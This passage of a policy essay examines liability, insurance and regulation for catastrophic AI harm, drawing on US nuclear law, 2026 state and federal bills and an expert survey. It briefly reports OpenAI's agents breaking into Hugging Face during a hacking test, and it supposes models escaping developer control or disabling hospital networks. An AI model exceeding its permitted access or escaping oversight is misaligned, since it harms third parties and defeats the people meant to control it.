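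The Supreme Court reversed that decision. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that Congress could limit liability to encourage a private industry, and that any figure it chose would be arbitrary because nobody could calculate the right one. He relied on the "extremely remote possibility" of an accident above the ceiling and on Congress's promise to act if one occurred. He thought victims got something in return, because they no longer had to prove fault or sue a utility that might soon run out of money. He answered the concern about carelessness by saying that the limit left the licensing process intact and that an accident would probably cost the utility itself more than anyone.

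The Three Mile Island accident happened nine months later and fits that last point. It ruined the reactor, but the public's claims came to only a small fraction of the ceiling.

Burger's appeal to low probability is harder to reconcile with the industry's own position. If an accident that exceeds the liability limit is extremely unlikely, insuring against it should be cheap, and the industry should not need the limit. But in 1956 and 1957 industry representatives told Congress that companies would not build reactors without one, and the trial court found that Duke probably could not finish its plants without the Act. Such an accident can be extremely unlikely and the industry can still need the limit if companies feared ruin more than the average cost, or if no insurer would sell the cover at any price.

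It is plausible that there would have been no private nuclear industry in the 1950s without a ceiling on liability, though the government might have built reactors itself. That doesn't show the ceiling was worth having. The economist Anthony Heyes argues in the magazine Regulation (2002) that if nobody would invest without a subsidy, its supporters still have to show that the investment is worthwhile. Lawmakers at first expected the protection to last ten years, long enough for the new industry to establish itself, but Congress has since extended it to 2065.

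Nobody has a reliable estimate of what the liability ceiling is worth to reactor owners. In 1990 Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell extrapolated from first-layer premiums to estimate its value at up to $33 million per reactor per year, in 2001 dollars. Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes corrected an error in 1998 and got about a tenth of that. Heyes later warned against trusting either figure, because the method assumes that insurers know the true odds of a catastrophe, and he was sure they didn't.

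The Congressional Budget Office's *Results and Implications of the Analysis*, from 2008, put the subsidy at about $600,000 per reactor per year, less than 1% of the cost of electricity from a new plant, though the office warned that this estimate was not precise. It also gave a rate of three $500 billion accidents in 100 million years, which implies an expected loss of only $15,000 a year. Owners could afford to pay for the whole risk if even the higher number is right, so the ceiling would be hard to justify. If Dubin and Rothwell were closer, the ceiling matters a great deal to the industry, but only because the public is carrying a large risk for it.

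### Did insurers make reactors safer?

Insurance tends to make people less careful because someone else pays for part of the damage, an effect economists call moral hazard. The Price-Anderson Act worsens this effect by charging a careless owner the same $158 million per reactor as a careful one. An insurer can counteract it by inspecting its customers and charging the careless ones more.

American Nuclear Insurers inspects reactors and adds surcharges for poor results. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* reports that the insurer's ratings correlate with the regulator's findings and with a safety index that an operator-run institute usually keeps private. This suggests that the inspectors can tell a safe plant from a less safe one, but it doesn't show that they made any plant safer. The surcharges can't create much financial pressure, since $1.1 million is roughly what a large reactor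 earns in a day if its electricity sells for $40 per megawatt-hour.

There is better evidence that insurers judged the risk well. A 1981 study inferred from their premiums that they expected serious damage to a reactor core about once in 400 years of operation. The government's Reactor Safety Study had estimated once in 20,000 years. A 1992 review of actual accidents found that the insurers, whose own money was at stake, had been more accurate. But a damaged core usually does little harm outside the plant, as at Three Mile Island, so Heyes could still be right that nobody knew the odds of a catastrophe.

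Sharing the cost of accidents may have improved safety more than the premiums did, because it gives each owner a reason to worry about everyone else's reactors. After Three Mile Island, the operators founded their institute to inspect one another, though perhaps mainly because another accident could have turned the public against all of them. Any of these effects is hard to separate from the work of government inspectors. Heyes also found almost no hard evidence on whether the liability ceiling made plants less safe.

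### What insurers cover when AI causes harm

Most insurance for AI losses comes from policies that don't mention AI. If an agent gives a client wrong information, the company that built it may claim under its professional liability policy. If an agent inside a machine injures someone, general liability insurance may pay. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) calls this "silent coverage" and warns that insurers have not priced it. Its lead author, Cristian Trout, also wrote *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* He works for a company that insures AI, so he has an interest in the success of AI insurance.

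In late 2025 insurance brokers generally expected these policies to pay for most of the AI losses seen so far, such as false statements by chatbots. American courts tend to side with the customer when a policy is ambiguous, so insurers have started to add explicit AI exclusions to their policies. A few insurers now sell policies that cover AI by name, but the terms vary widely.

Ordinary insurance policies have never offered much cover for catastrophes. They almost certainly exclude losses from warlike acts, radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, and they limit what the insurer pays for any single error. A developer whose agent shut down a power grid would probably have to pay the claims itself.

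Little is publicly known about what insurance frontier developers have bought. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for AI risks, although one of its sources said the true figure was much lower. OpenAI had also considered setting aside investors' money to insure itself. Anthropic's insurance did not even cover its copyright settlement in full. The largest technology companies can use a captive, an insurer that they own and that covers only them. A captive can hold money for claims, but the parent company still bears the loss, and no outsider has a reason to check the risk.

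Trout and colleagues think businesses could buy billions of dollars of insurance that explicitly covers AI by 2030, if insurers cooperate on incident records, safety standards and models of large losses. That would match the largest existing policies, which cover airlines and nuclear operators. A company might get $20 billion of cover by combining several policies. All American property and casualty insurers together hold about $1.1 trillion in surplus, which they also need for hurricanes, fires and car crashes. A disaster that killed a million people would cost about $13 trillion, or about 12 times that surplus. Private insurance could therefore pay for a very bad industrial accident caused by AI, but not for a pandemic.

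Insurers can also make a disaster worse by withdrawing coverage afterward. The attacks of September 11, 2001 cost them $32.5 billion. They then excluded terrorism from their policies or charged far more to cover it, and Chicago's O'Hare Airport paid more than 275 times as much for each dollar of coverage. Trout and colleagues estimate that an AI catastrophe with only about $100 billion in direct damage could cost several trillion dollars in lost output if it set off an economic slowdown and insurers reacted the same way.

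### When insurers reduce risk

Insurers have sometimes prevented a great deal of harm. Car insurers developed crash tests long before the government did and lobbied for compulsory airbags. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that insurance reduces harm overall only when such efforts prevent more harm than moral hazard causes, and sets out the conditions that make this likely.

An insurer will inspect a customer closely if the policy is large enough to justify the expense, so it can monitor a few big customers better than thousands of small ones. It learns most when losses follow soon after the mistakes that caused them. Asbestos makers were insured for decades before the lawsuits began, and by then it was too late for higher premiums to prevent the harm. Stable technology and settled law also help, because an insurer has to know which precautions will still matter next year.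 Insurers have more trouble with deliberate crime, since attackers adapt to precautions.

Under a negligence rule, an insurer can cut its payouts by preventing accidents or by making negligence harder to prove. Some cyber insurers have hired lawyers who hide damaging findings. Trout prefers strict liability because it leaves insurers less to gain from hiding evidence.

Insurers of frontier AI would have a few large customers, but hardly any of the other conditions hold. The length of the tasks that agents can finish alone has been doubling about every four months, according to Trout and colleagues, so last year's losses are a poor guide to next year's. The law is unsettled, and several of the worst scenarios involve criminals. Insurers also do much better with dangers they have thought about beforehand. Life insurers had modeled pandemics and got through COVID-19 fairly well, while insurers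 of business interruption had not imagined long lockdowns and lost heavily. An AI catastrophe could easily be one that nobody has modeled.

### Compulsory cover

Trout mainly proposes a law requiring only the leading developers to carry perhaps $2 billion or more each in insurance against a short list of catastrophes. The law would forbid the usual exclusions and bar developers from using insurers they own (captives). He thinks a broader law with a limit of around $100 million would achieve little, because insurers would spread their attention over many small risks and wait for losses before acting.

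The lack of loss data raises the price of AI catastrophe cover. Trout's conversations with insurers suggest that a few hundred million dollars of cover would cost 6% to 10% of the policy limit each year, compared with about 0.2% for a nuclear site. Insurers might not sell cover much above $500 million at all. An insurer that charges 10% breaks even if it pays out in full once a decade, but insurers charge extra for risks they can't measure, so the price doesn't mean they expect a catastrophe that often. It does mean that developers' assurances that a catastrophe is unlikely have not persuaded insurers.

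If nobody will sell the required insurance, the law is effectively a ban. Trout calls that a "pyrrhic victory" and would have the government force insurers into a joint pool, much as American Nuclear Insurers was formed. Someone who agrees with the judge in *Powell v. Fall* might answer that a model nobody will insure should not be on the market. That is right if insurers refuse because they have examined the model and found it dangerous, but not if they refuse because they don't know how to examine it.

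A rich developer could easily afford the premium. At a 10% rate, $2 billion of cover costs $200 million a year, a tiny fraction of what Anthropic had on hand in October. A discount for good behavior would therefore have as little effect as the surcharges on reactors. Most of the benefit would have to come from the insurer's right to inspect models and to refuse cover until the developer fixes the problems the insurer finds. Moral hazard should be modest as long as the developer remains liable for everything above $2 billion.

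### An industry mutual

A mutual is an insurer owned by its customers. Reactor owners already have one, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which pays for damage to their own plants. Trout would prefer an AI mutual to a pool of ordinary insurers. The mutual would return its surplus to its members, so they would want to prevent one another's accidents. It could also borrow engineers from them, which would partly make up for the lack of loss data, because the people who understand the models mostly work for the developers.

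The small number of AI firms makes it much harder to spread the cost. The 95 reactors can raise $15 billion by paying $158 million each. Five AI developers paying the same amount would raise only $790 million. To match the nuclear fund, each would need to pay $3 billion, which Alphabet could afford but a start-up probably could not.

On the other hand, having few members reduces moral hazard. With equal shares, the owner of one reactor pays about 1% of the second layer after its own accident, while one of five developers would pay 20%. Each member would also notice the cost of a careless rival. But the members compete fiercely and may not want to show each other their models. Being few, they could also agree on weak standards more easily than strict ones.

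Correlated losses are a bigger danger to a mutual than to most insurers. Developers use similar training methods, so the same flaw might appear in several models at once. More than 80% of business deployments depend on three providers. Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude losses caused by a failure at a model provider for now. Even a single accident could hurt every member if governments reacted by restricting the whole industry. Japan shut down all its reactors within 14 months of the Fukushima disaster. If American regulators did the same, reactor owners would have to pay for the accident while their plants earned nothing. Members of an AI developers' mutual could face the same problem.

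### Catastrophe bonds

A developer could also issue catastrophe bonds to investors, who might put $1 billion into a trust for three years in exchange for high interest. If a specified disaster happens, the money goes to pay for the damage. Otherwise, the investors get it back. Because the trust holds the money from the start, victims don't depend on whether a struggling company or insurer can still pay. Alphabet has used such bonds to insure against earthquakes.

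Earthquake bonds work because seismologists can estimate the odds of a quake and instruments can confirm its size. AI catastrophes have no comparable record for estimating the odds, and experts might argue for months over whether a model caused a particular outbreak. Investors may also own shares in AI companies, which would fall in the same disaster, so they would demand even more interest. The small number of firms matters less here, since one developer can issue a bond on its own. The bonds would do little to make anyone careful, because bondholders do not inspect laboratories, but they would add to the money for victims and give the public a market price for the risk.

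### A government backstop

Only a government can spread a loss of several hundred billion dollars over decades, as Japan is doing for TEPCO. It can keep paying when every private insurer has lost money at once, so it is best placed to cover correlated losses. It can promise help without any loss data, but it needs some estimate of the risk to charge for that promise.

Free protection would create the most moral hazard of any of these schemes, because a developer that expects a rescue has little reason to fear losses the state will cover. The Price-Anderson Act now charges large reactors nothing for the chance that Congress will cover losses above the liability ceiling. An AI backstop should charge a fee that rises with the danger, such as the one Trout suggested in 2024 for each training run, though a few very large companies would then lobby hard to keep it low. Tran also asks why the public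 should underwrite a private technology that is less clearly a public good than vaccines or clean energy. But victims will need help whether or not developers deserve public support. The state will probably have to pay something anyway, so it should collect the fee first.

### Should AI developers get a ceiling too?

The nuclear precedent gives little support for a cap on AI developers' liability. The main argument for the nuclear cap in 1957 was that private companies would not build reactors without one. AI companies already exist, and investors bought Anthropic's shares despite its warning about uninsured catastrophes.

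A limit on liability could also leave victims worse off. The nuclear scheme gives them access to far more than a single utility could usually pay. But a limit of $16.3 billion would be about one-eighth of what Anthropic had on hand, so victims of a larger disaster would lose money they could otherwise have collected. Trout replies that beyond some level of damage, developers would take about the same care with or without the limit. That may be true, but it wouldn't compensate the victims. Burger answered the charge that a limit encourages carelessness by pointing out that reactors need a license, but the United States has no such licensing system for frontier models.

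Channelling is the more useful part of the Act for AI. If one company is liable for a catastrophe, its customers and suppliers don't each have to insure the same risk, so the limited supply of insurance can cover more. But the Act puts the liability on the company that runs the reactor, while most AI proposals put it on the company that builds the model. When customers use a model through the developer's own servers, the developer is in much the same position as a reactor's operator and can shut the model off. The comparison is weaker for models with published weights.

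### When nobody survives to claim

A private insurer has no reason to charge for the risk of human extinction, however likely it thinks extinction is, because nobody would be left to file a claim.

This affects lesser catastrophes too, because an insurer can lose only as much as it has promised to pay. Suppose a safeguard would turn a $2 trillion catastrophe into a $5 billion accident. An insurer with a $2 billion policy pays $2 billion either way, so it has no financial reason to demand the safeguard. It would rather the developer spent the money on preventing ordinary accidents.

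Trout accepts that extinction is uninsurable, but expects precautions against smaller catastrophes to make extinction less likely too. Some precautions should, such as better containment of agents. The government fee he proposes could also reflect the risk of extinction. That part of the fee would be a tax, since it would buy no coverage, and it could do some good only if the government spent the money on safety before the catastrophe.

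## Required safeguards: from California's SB 1047 to the Senate's 2026 proposals

A government can require safeguards before anyone gets hurt, including those that neither insurers nor developers have a financial reason to pay for. California's legislature tried this in 2024 with SB 1047, but the governor vetoed the bill. California, New York and the European Union have since adopted rules for frontier developers, and Congress has been considering several more.

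### When rules work better than lawsuits

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Steven Shavell compared the two approaches by considering who knows more about the risk, whether the people who create it could pay for the harm, how likely they are to escape a lawsuit, and what each approach costs to run.

Companies usually know more than officials about their own risks, which is a reason to rely on lawsuits rather than required safeguards. A factory owner knows better than an official what the machines can do and what a repair costs, so it makes sense to charge the owner for any harm and let the owner choose the precautions. AI developers also know their own models best, but governments know some relevant things that developers don't. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) quotes a Senate committee aide who thought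 that testing a model's ability to design a biological or nuclear weapon might require national security expertise. A government can also collect incident reports from every developer, while a single developer may not know to look for a problem that another has found. Anthropic, for example, searched its records for break-ins only after OpenAI announced its own.

Developers' limited ability to pay for harm is a reason to favor rules over liability, because a rule can require more care against a larger catastrophe even if the developer could never pay for the damage.

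Another argument for rules is that people who cause harm may escape being sued. Shavell had in mind harms that affect many people slightly, take years to appear, or can't easily be traced to anyone. If a model helped someone start a pandemic, investigators might never learn which model it was, or that a model was involved at all.

Lawsuits usually cost less to administer than inspections, because courts act only after someone is harmed, while inspectors have to visit every firm. This advantage matters less for AI because there are so few frontier developers. Suppose ten of them each paid $10 million a year for audits. The $100 million total would be worth spending if the audits reduced the annual chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe by one in 10,000.

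Shavell concluded that many dangerous activities need both approaches. Frontier AI looks like one of them, with a stronger case for rules than most.

### From a duty of care to a duty to publish

SB 1047, by California state senator Scott Wiener, covered models whose training used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million in computing power. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. They would also have had to be able to shut a model down, hire an outside auditor every year, and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk. After Anthropic and others objected to enforcement before any harm occurred, lawmakers limited the main penalties to violations that harmed people or property, led to theft, or created an imminent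 threat to public safety.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. He wrote that covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. The concern is reasonable, but a year later he signed SB 53, which also covers only models trained with an enormous amount of computing power.

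SB 53 replaced the duty of care with a requirement that developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. Developers must also publish a report with each new frontier model. They must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

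New York made a similar change. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after lawmakers agreed to rewrite it to resemble California's law. The rewrite removed the prohibition and cut the maximum fine to $3 million.

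The European Union's AI Act kept a duty to reduce the danger. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer of such a model must test it, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must reduce the systemic risks it finds and protect the model against theft.

| Rule | Threshold | Main duty | Maximum penalty | Status in December 2026 |
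|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in computing power | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harm | 10% of the cost of the model's computing power, then 30% | Never became law |
| SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations, plus $500 million in revenue for the framework | Publish a safety framework, follow it and report incidents | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
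| RAISE Act | Much the same as SB 53 | Much the same, but with 72 hours to report incidents | $1 million, then $3 million | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ operations | Test models, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties apply since August 2025, fines since August 2026; models already on sale have until August 2027 |

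These penalties differ greatly. If a developer skipped the $2 million test from the train crash example after promising it in its framework, California could fine it $1 million, half of what it saved. The European maximum for a company with $50 billion in revenue is $1.5 billion.

### What a developer who expects no catastrophe must still do

These laws would all apply to a developer above their thresholds, even if its leaders sincerely put the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, because the thresholds depend on computing power and revenue.

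In California, the developer must still report incidents and publish how it would recognize a dangerous model. It may not punish employees who warn the authorities about a catastrophic risk, or make materially false or misleading statements about that risk. The law excuses a mistaken statement only if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. The developer's leaders therefore need some basis for publicly putting the risk at "one in a billion."

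But SB 53 does not require a developer to treat the danger as greater than the developer believes it is. The developer sets its own danger levels, and if a model reaches them, the law does not forbid its release unless the developer's framework does. SB 3444 had the same weakness, and it also offered immunity in return for the documents, which SB 53 does not.

European law gives less weight to the developer's opinion. The AI Act defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity, so a low probability alone doesn't establish that a risk is small. A developer may argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size, but it has to supply the evidence, and the European Commission decides. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to dismiss a catastrophic risk, which is where Huw Price thinks it belongs.

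### The federal proposals of 2026

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act on June 4. It would apply much of California's law nationwide, with the same revenue threshold and nearly the same definition of catastrophic risk. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that large developers would also have to hire federally licensed auditors to assess them twice a year, and that the auditors would have to alert prosecutors to any imminent catastrophic risk.

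For three years, the draft would override state laws that specifically regulate how developers build AI models. That could include the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois. The draft would not affect more general laws, so victims could still sue for negligence. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objected that the draft turns the minimum set by the states into a federal maximum. Supporters of a single national standard reply that differing state laws are costly and confusing, an argument made in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain in Senator Cantwell's Frontier AI* (Londono, 2026), from the libertarian Cato Institute. Overriding state laws is easier to defend when the federal law contains most of the same duties, as this draft does.

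On July 23, Obernolte, Trahan and others introduced the FRONTIER Act, a separate bill drawn from the draft (Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). It would also set uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). This bill too will lapse if this Congress does not pass it.

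Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar discussed reviving the duty of care that California had dropped. *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026) reported that developers would have to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block a model it considered unsafe, and the developer could challenge that decision in federal court. The commerce secretary could also demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps and send in government auditors (Ya Libnan, *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*, 2026). The bill would have stopped states from enforcing their own laws on some of the same risks.

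Cruz canceled one committee session on AI legislation before the August recess, and the negotiators had published no text by mid-September, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The talks had stalled by the end of the month. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) quotes Cruz as saying that the committee could not take up a bill until after the November election.

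Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, published a framework on October 7. Federal scientists would write the safety standards, and developers could not release a covered model until an independent audit confirmed that it met them (Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026)). This is the strictest of the four proposals, because a model would need approval before release even if nobody had found anything wrong with it. It is the least developed, since Cantwell has published principles but no legislative text or penalties. None of her six main principles mentions overriding state law.

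Anthropic has its own draft bill, which became public through a Politico report in October. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) summarizes it. Independent evaluators would assess the most advanced models periodically and report certain imminent risks to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing an assessment. The department could then ask a federal judge to suspend the model, but only if the model posed a "foreseeable, imminent risk" of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in damage, by creating or releasing a biological weapon, escaping its developer's control, or carrying out a cyberattack. Other federal agencies could not suspend a model, and the bill would override some state rules on disclosure, incident reports and outside evaluation.

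Critics accused Anthropic of deciding how many deaths are acceptable, which is somewhat unfair because the numbers in its draft are nearly the same as those in California's law and the Great American AI Act. But in California the numbers determine which risks a developer must write about, while in Anthropic's draft they limit when the government can intervene.

The word "imminent" limits the government more than the draft's numbers do. Suppose tests suggest that a model has a one in 1,000 chance of helping someone start a pandemic that kills a million people within the next five years. That is 1,000 expected deaths, but a judge could easily find that the risk was not imminent. The risk from an agent about to disable a hospital network with 60 patients on ventilators would qualify. Anthropic could reply that a government should not be able to stop a company's work over a speculative fear,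 and that regular evaluations would catch slower dangers. But the extinction risk that Anthropic's leaders describe develops over years, and under this draft the government might be unable to act on it until very late.

None of these proposals had become law by early December. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and are preparing bills on testing and company liability, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026). Londono points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (2026) that any such bill will have to survive a presidential veto. Donald Trump said in September that existing powers were enough.

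### Tort law as gap-filler or centerpiece

In a 2024 article for Lawfare, Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung argued that tort law should mainly fill gaps until governments adopt proper safety rules. They doubted that tort law could deal with the largest harms or develop as fast as the technology. They also worried that some developers would irrationally go ahead despite the threat of liability.

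Weil replied that liability should be at the center and that regulation should fill the gaps. He thinks regulators understand frontier AI less well than developers do, so they will make some rules too strict and others too lax. If a rule is clearly worth its cost, a developer who expects to pay for accidents will probably do what it requires anyway. Rules also give developers little reason to look for new precautions.

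Weil's argument is weakest for developers who consider a catastrophe unlikely, because liability works through the developer's own estimate of the risk. The $80 million safeguard prevents $500 million in expected harm when the chance of catastrophe is one in 1,000. But a developer that believes the chance is one in a million expects the safeguard to save it only $500,000, so it won't buy it even if a court could somehow make it pay in full. Damages would have to be more than 100 times larger to make the safeguard worth buying. A regulator can require the safeguard whatever the developer believes.

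Weil answers that legislatures could require developers to carry more insurance for models with more dangerous capabilities. Before releasing a model, a developer would then have to persuade an insurer to cover it or investors to put up the money. He concedes that this is partly regulation. The proposal also narrows the disagreement, because both sides would let someone other than the developer judge the risk, though they would still disagree about whether to give that job to an insurer or an official. For the risk of extinction, it should go to an official, since an insurer would never have to pay the claim.

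Weil also accepts direct rules in some cases. Developers may need official help to protect their models from foreign governments' hackers, and he thinks models with published weights may need their own regulation. Van der Merwe and his colleagues wanted to keep lawsuits, which remain useful against dangers that first show up in small accidents.

### The precautionary principle

A regulator must also decide how much precaution to require against a risk that nobody can measure. The strictest version of the precautionary principle would prohibit an activity until its supporters prove it safe. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein rejected that version in *Laws of Fear* (2005) because precautions can be dangerous too. Banning a new drug protects patients from its side effects but leaves them with the disease, so the strict principle would forbid both approving and banning it.

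Sunstein proposed a narrower rule in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2007), under which regulators should take full account of a catastrophe's expected harm even if the catastrophe is very unlikely. They may reasonably spend somewhat more than the expected harm to avoid it, as people do when they buy insurance. If nobody can assign probabilities, it can make sense to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In each case, regulators should also consider the precaution's own costs and risks.

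The advice about worst outcomes is hard to apply to AI. The worst outcome of building it is extinction, but someone could argue that the worst outcome of not building it is also extinction, from a pandemic that AI would have stopped. The rule gives no way to choose between them without some judgment of which is more likely, and the regulators lacked probabilities.

Sunstein's warning that precautions can create risks is well supported. After the Fukushima accident, Japan closed its reactors and replaced their output with fossil fuels, which raised electricity prices. The economists Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi estimated that people used less heating as a result, and that the extra deaths in cold weather outnumbered those from the accident. A precaution also caused harm in AI, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. A law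 that requires more of these tests without requiring secure places to run them could cause the accidents it is meant to prevent.

This is a reason to compare precautions rather than forgo them. A $2 million test is worth running if it lowers the probability of a $1 trillion catastrophe by at least 0.0002 percentage points. A $100 billion pause would have to lower it by at least 10 percentage points. People whose estimates of the danger differ by a factor of 1,000 may therefore agree on the test but disagree about the pause.

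### Whom 272 experts held responsible

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 experts on 24 kinds of AI risk. The survey ran for three rounds in late 2025 and used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's reasons, and can then revise their answers. For each risk, the experts divided their confidence among five levels of severity over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic.

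The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome if organizations and governments continued their existing practices. Of the five most severe risks, they gave the highest probability, 21.5%, to AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design. They gave competition between developers or states 16.6%. With what the study calls pragmatic mitigations, five risks remained above 10% and all 24 above 5%.

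An outcome counted as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion, or did comparable damage to something like democracy, so these figures do not mean that experts expect mass deaths. Fukushima has cost over $90 billion, and a disaster only slightly more expensive would qualify. The 24 risks overlap, so their probabilities cannot be added together. Saeri and colleagues describe the results as averages of personal belief, and people who worry about AI may have been more willing to take part. Still, most of these experts would evidently reject the claim that a catastrophe is too improbable to plan for.

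The experts assigned the most responsibility for addressing the risks to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. They considered users and the public the most vulnerable. The study defined responsibility by who is able to address a risk, who ought to, and whose failure to act would let the harm happen. This is prospective responsibility, so the answers do not show who should pay damages afterwards. But they count against both developers who say safety is the government's job and governments that leave it to developers.

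### Should compliance protect a developer from lawsuits?

A developer that follows every rule may still cause a disaster. American courts generally treat compliance with a safety law as evidence of reasonable care, but not as proof. Violating a safety law often establishes negligence if the law was meant to prevent the kind of accident that occurred.

The nuclear industry tested this principle in *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* (1984). Plutonium from a federally licensed plant in Oklahoma had contaminated Karen Silkwood, who worked there, and a jury awarded her estate $10 million in punitive damages. The company argued that only federal regulators could govern nuclear safety, but the Supreme Court held that federal regulation did not rule out such an award.

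Shavell gives a good reason for this approach. A rule has to suit the typical firm, and some firms are more dangerous. Suppose the law requires $10 million of testing, and one developer learns from its data that a further test costing $5 million would prevent $50 million in expected harm. If compliance protects the developer from lawsuits, it has no financial reason to run the extra test.

The opposite view is more persuasive when an agency has examined the specific product. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court barred a patient's claims over a heart catheter that burst, because the Food and Drug Administration had approved that device. The agency spent an average of 1,200 hours on each such review. If juries could overrule its judgment one case at a time, manufacturers might withhold devices that save more people than they injure.

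No American agency examines frontier models in this way before release. A developer that complies with SB 53 has mostly complied with a document it wrote itself, which is weak evidence that it was careful. Even under Cantwell's framework, protection should cover only the dangers the auditors examined, and a developer that withheld an alarming result should lose that protection. TEPCO would not have qualified, because it withheld its tsunami estimate. A reasonable compromise would spare a compliant and honest developer from punitive damages but still make it compensate the victims.

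Developers that sell to the military may already have broader protection. Under *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a contractor can avoid liability for a defective design if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the contractor disclosed the dangers it knew about. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal for federal hazard levels and independent examiners, warns that such protections could shield AI companies from responsibility even for risks they should have anticipated. The warning is reasonable because the defense doesn't require a contractor to disclose dangers it should have discovered but didn't.

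### What the state has to answer for

If the government can block a model and chooses not to, it shares responsibility for any harm that follows, but victims may be unable to win compensation from it. Fukushima's evacuees lost their case against the Japanese state. In the United States, the Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the government for its employees' negligence but exempts decisions that involve policy judgment.

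That exemption does not apply when officials ignore a specific duty, because they have no discretion to do so. In *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), the family of a baby who caught polio from a vaccine claimed that officials had licensed it without first receiving the required test data. The Supreme Court let the claim proceed for that reason.

The wording of an AI law therefore affects whether the government can be held to account. Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department could ask a judge to suspend a dangerous model. If it decided not to, victims would probably have no claim. If the law required the department to review each evaluator's warning within a week and publish its reasons, a failure to do so would be much harder to defend in court. Voters could also see who received the warning and what they did about it.
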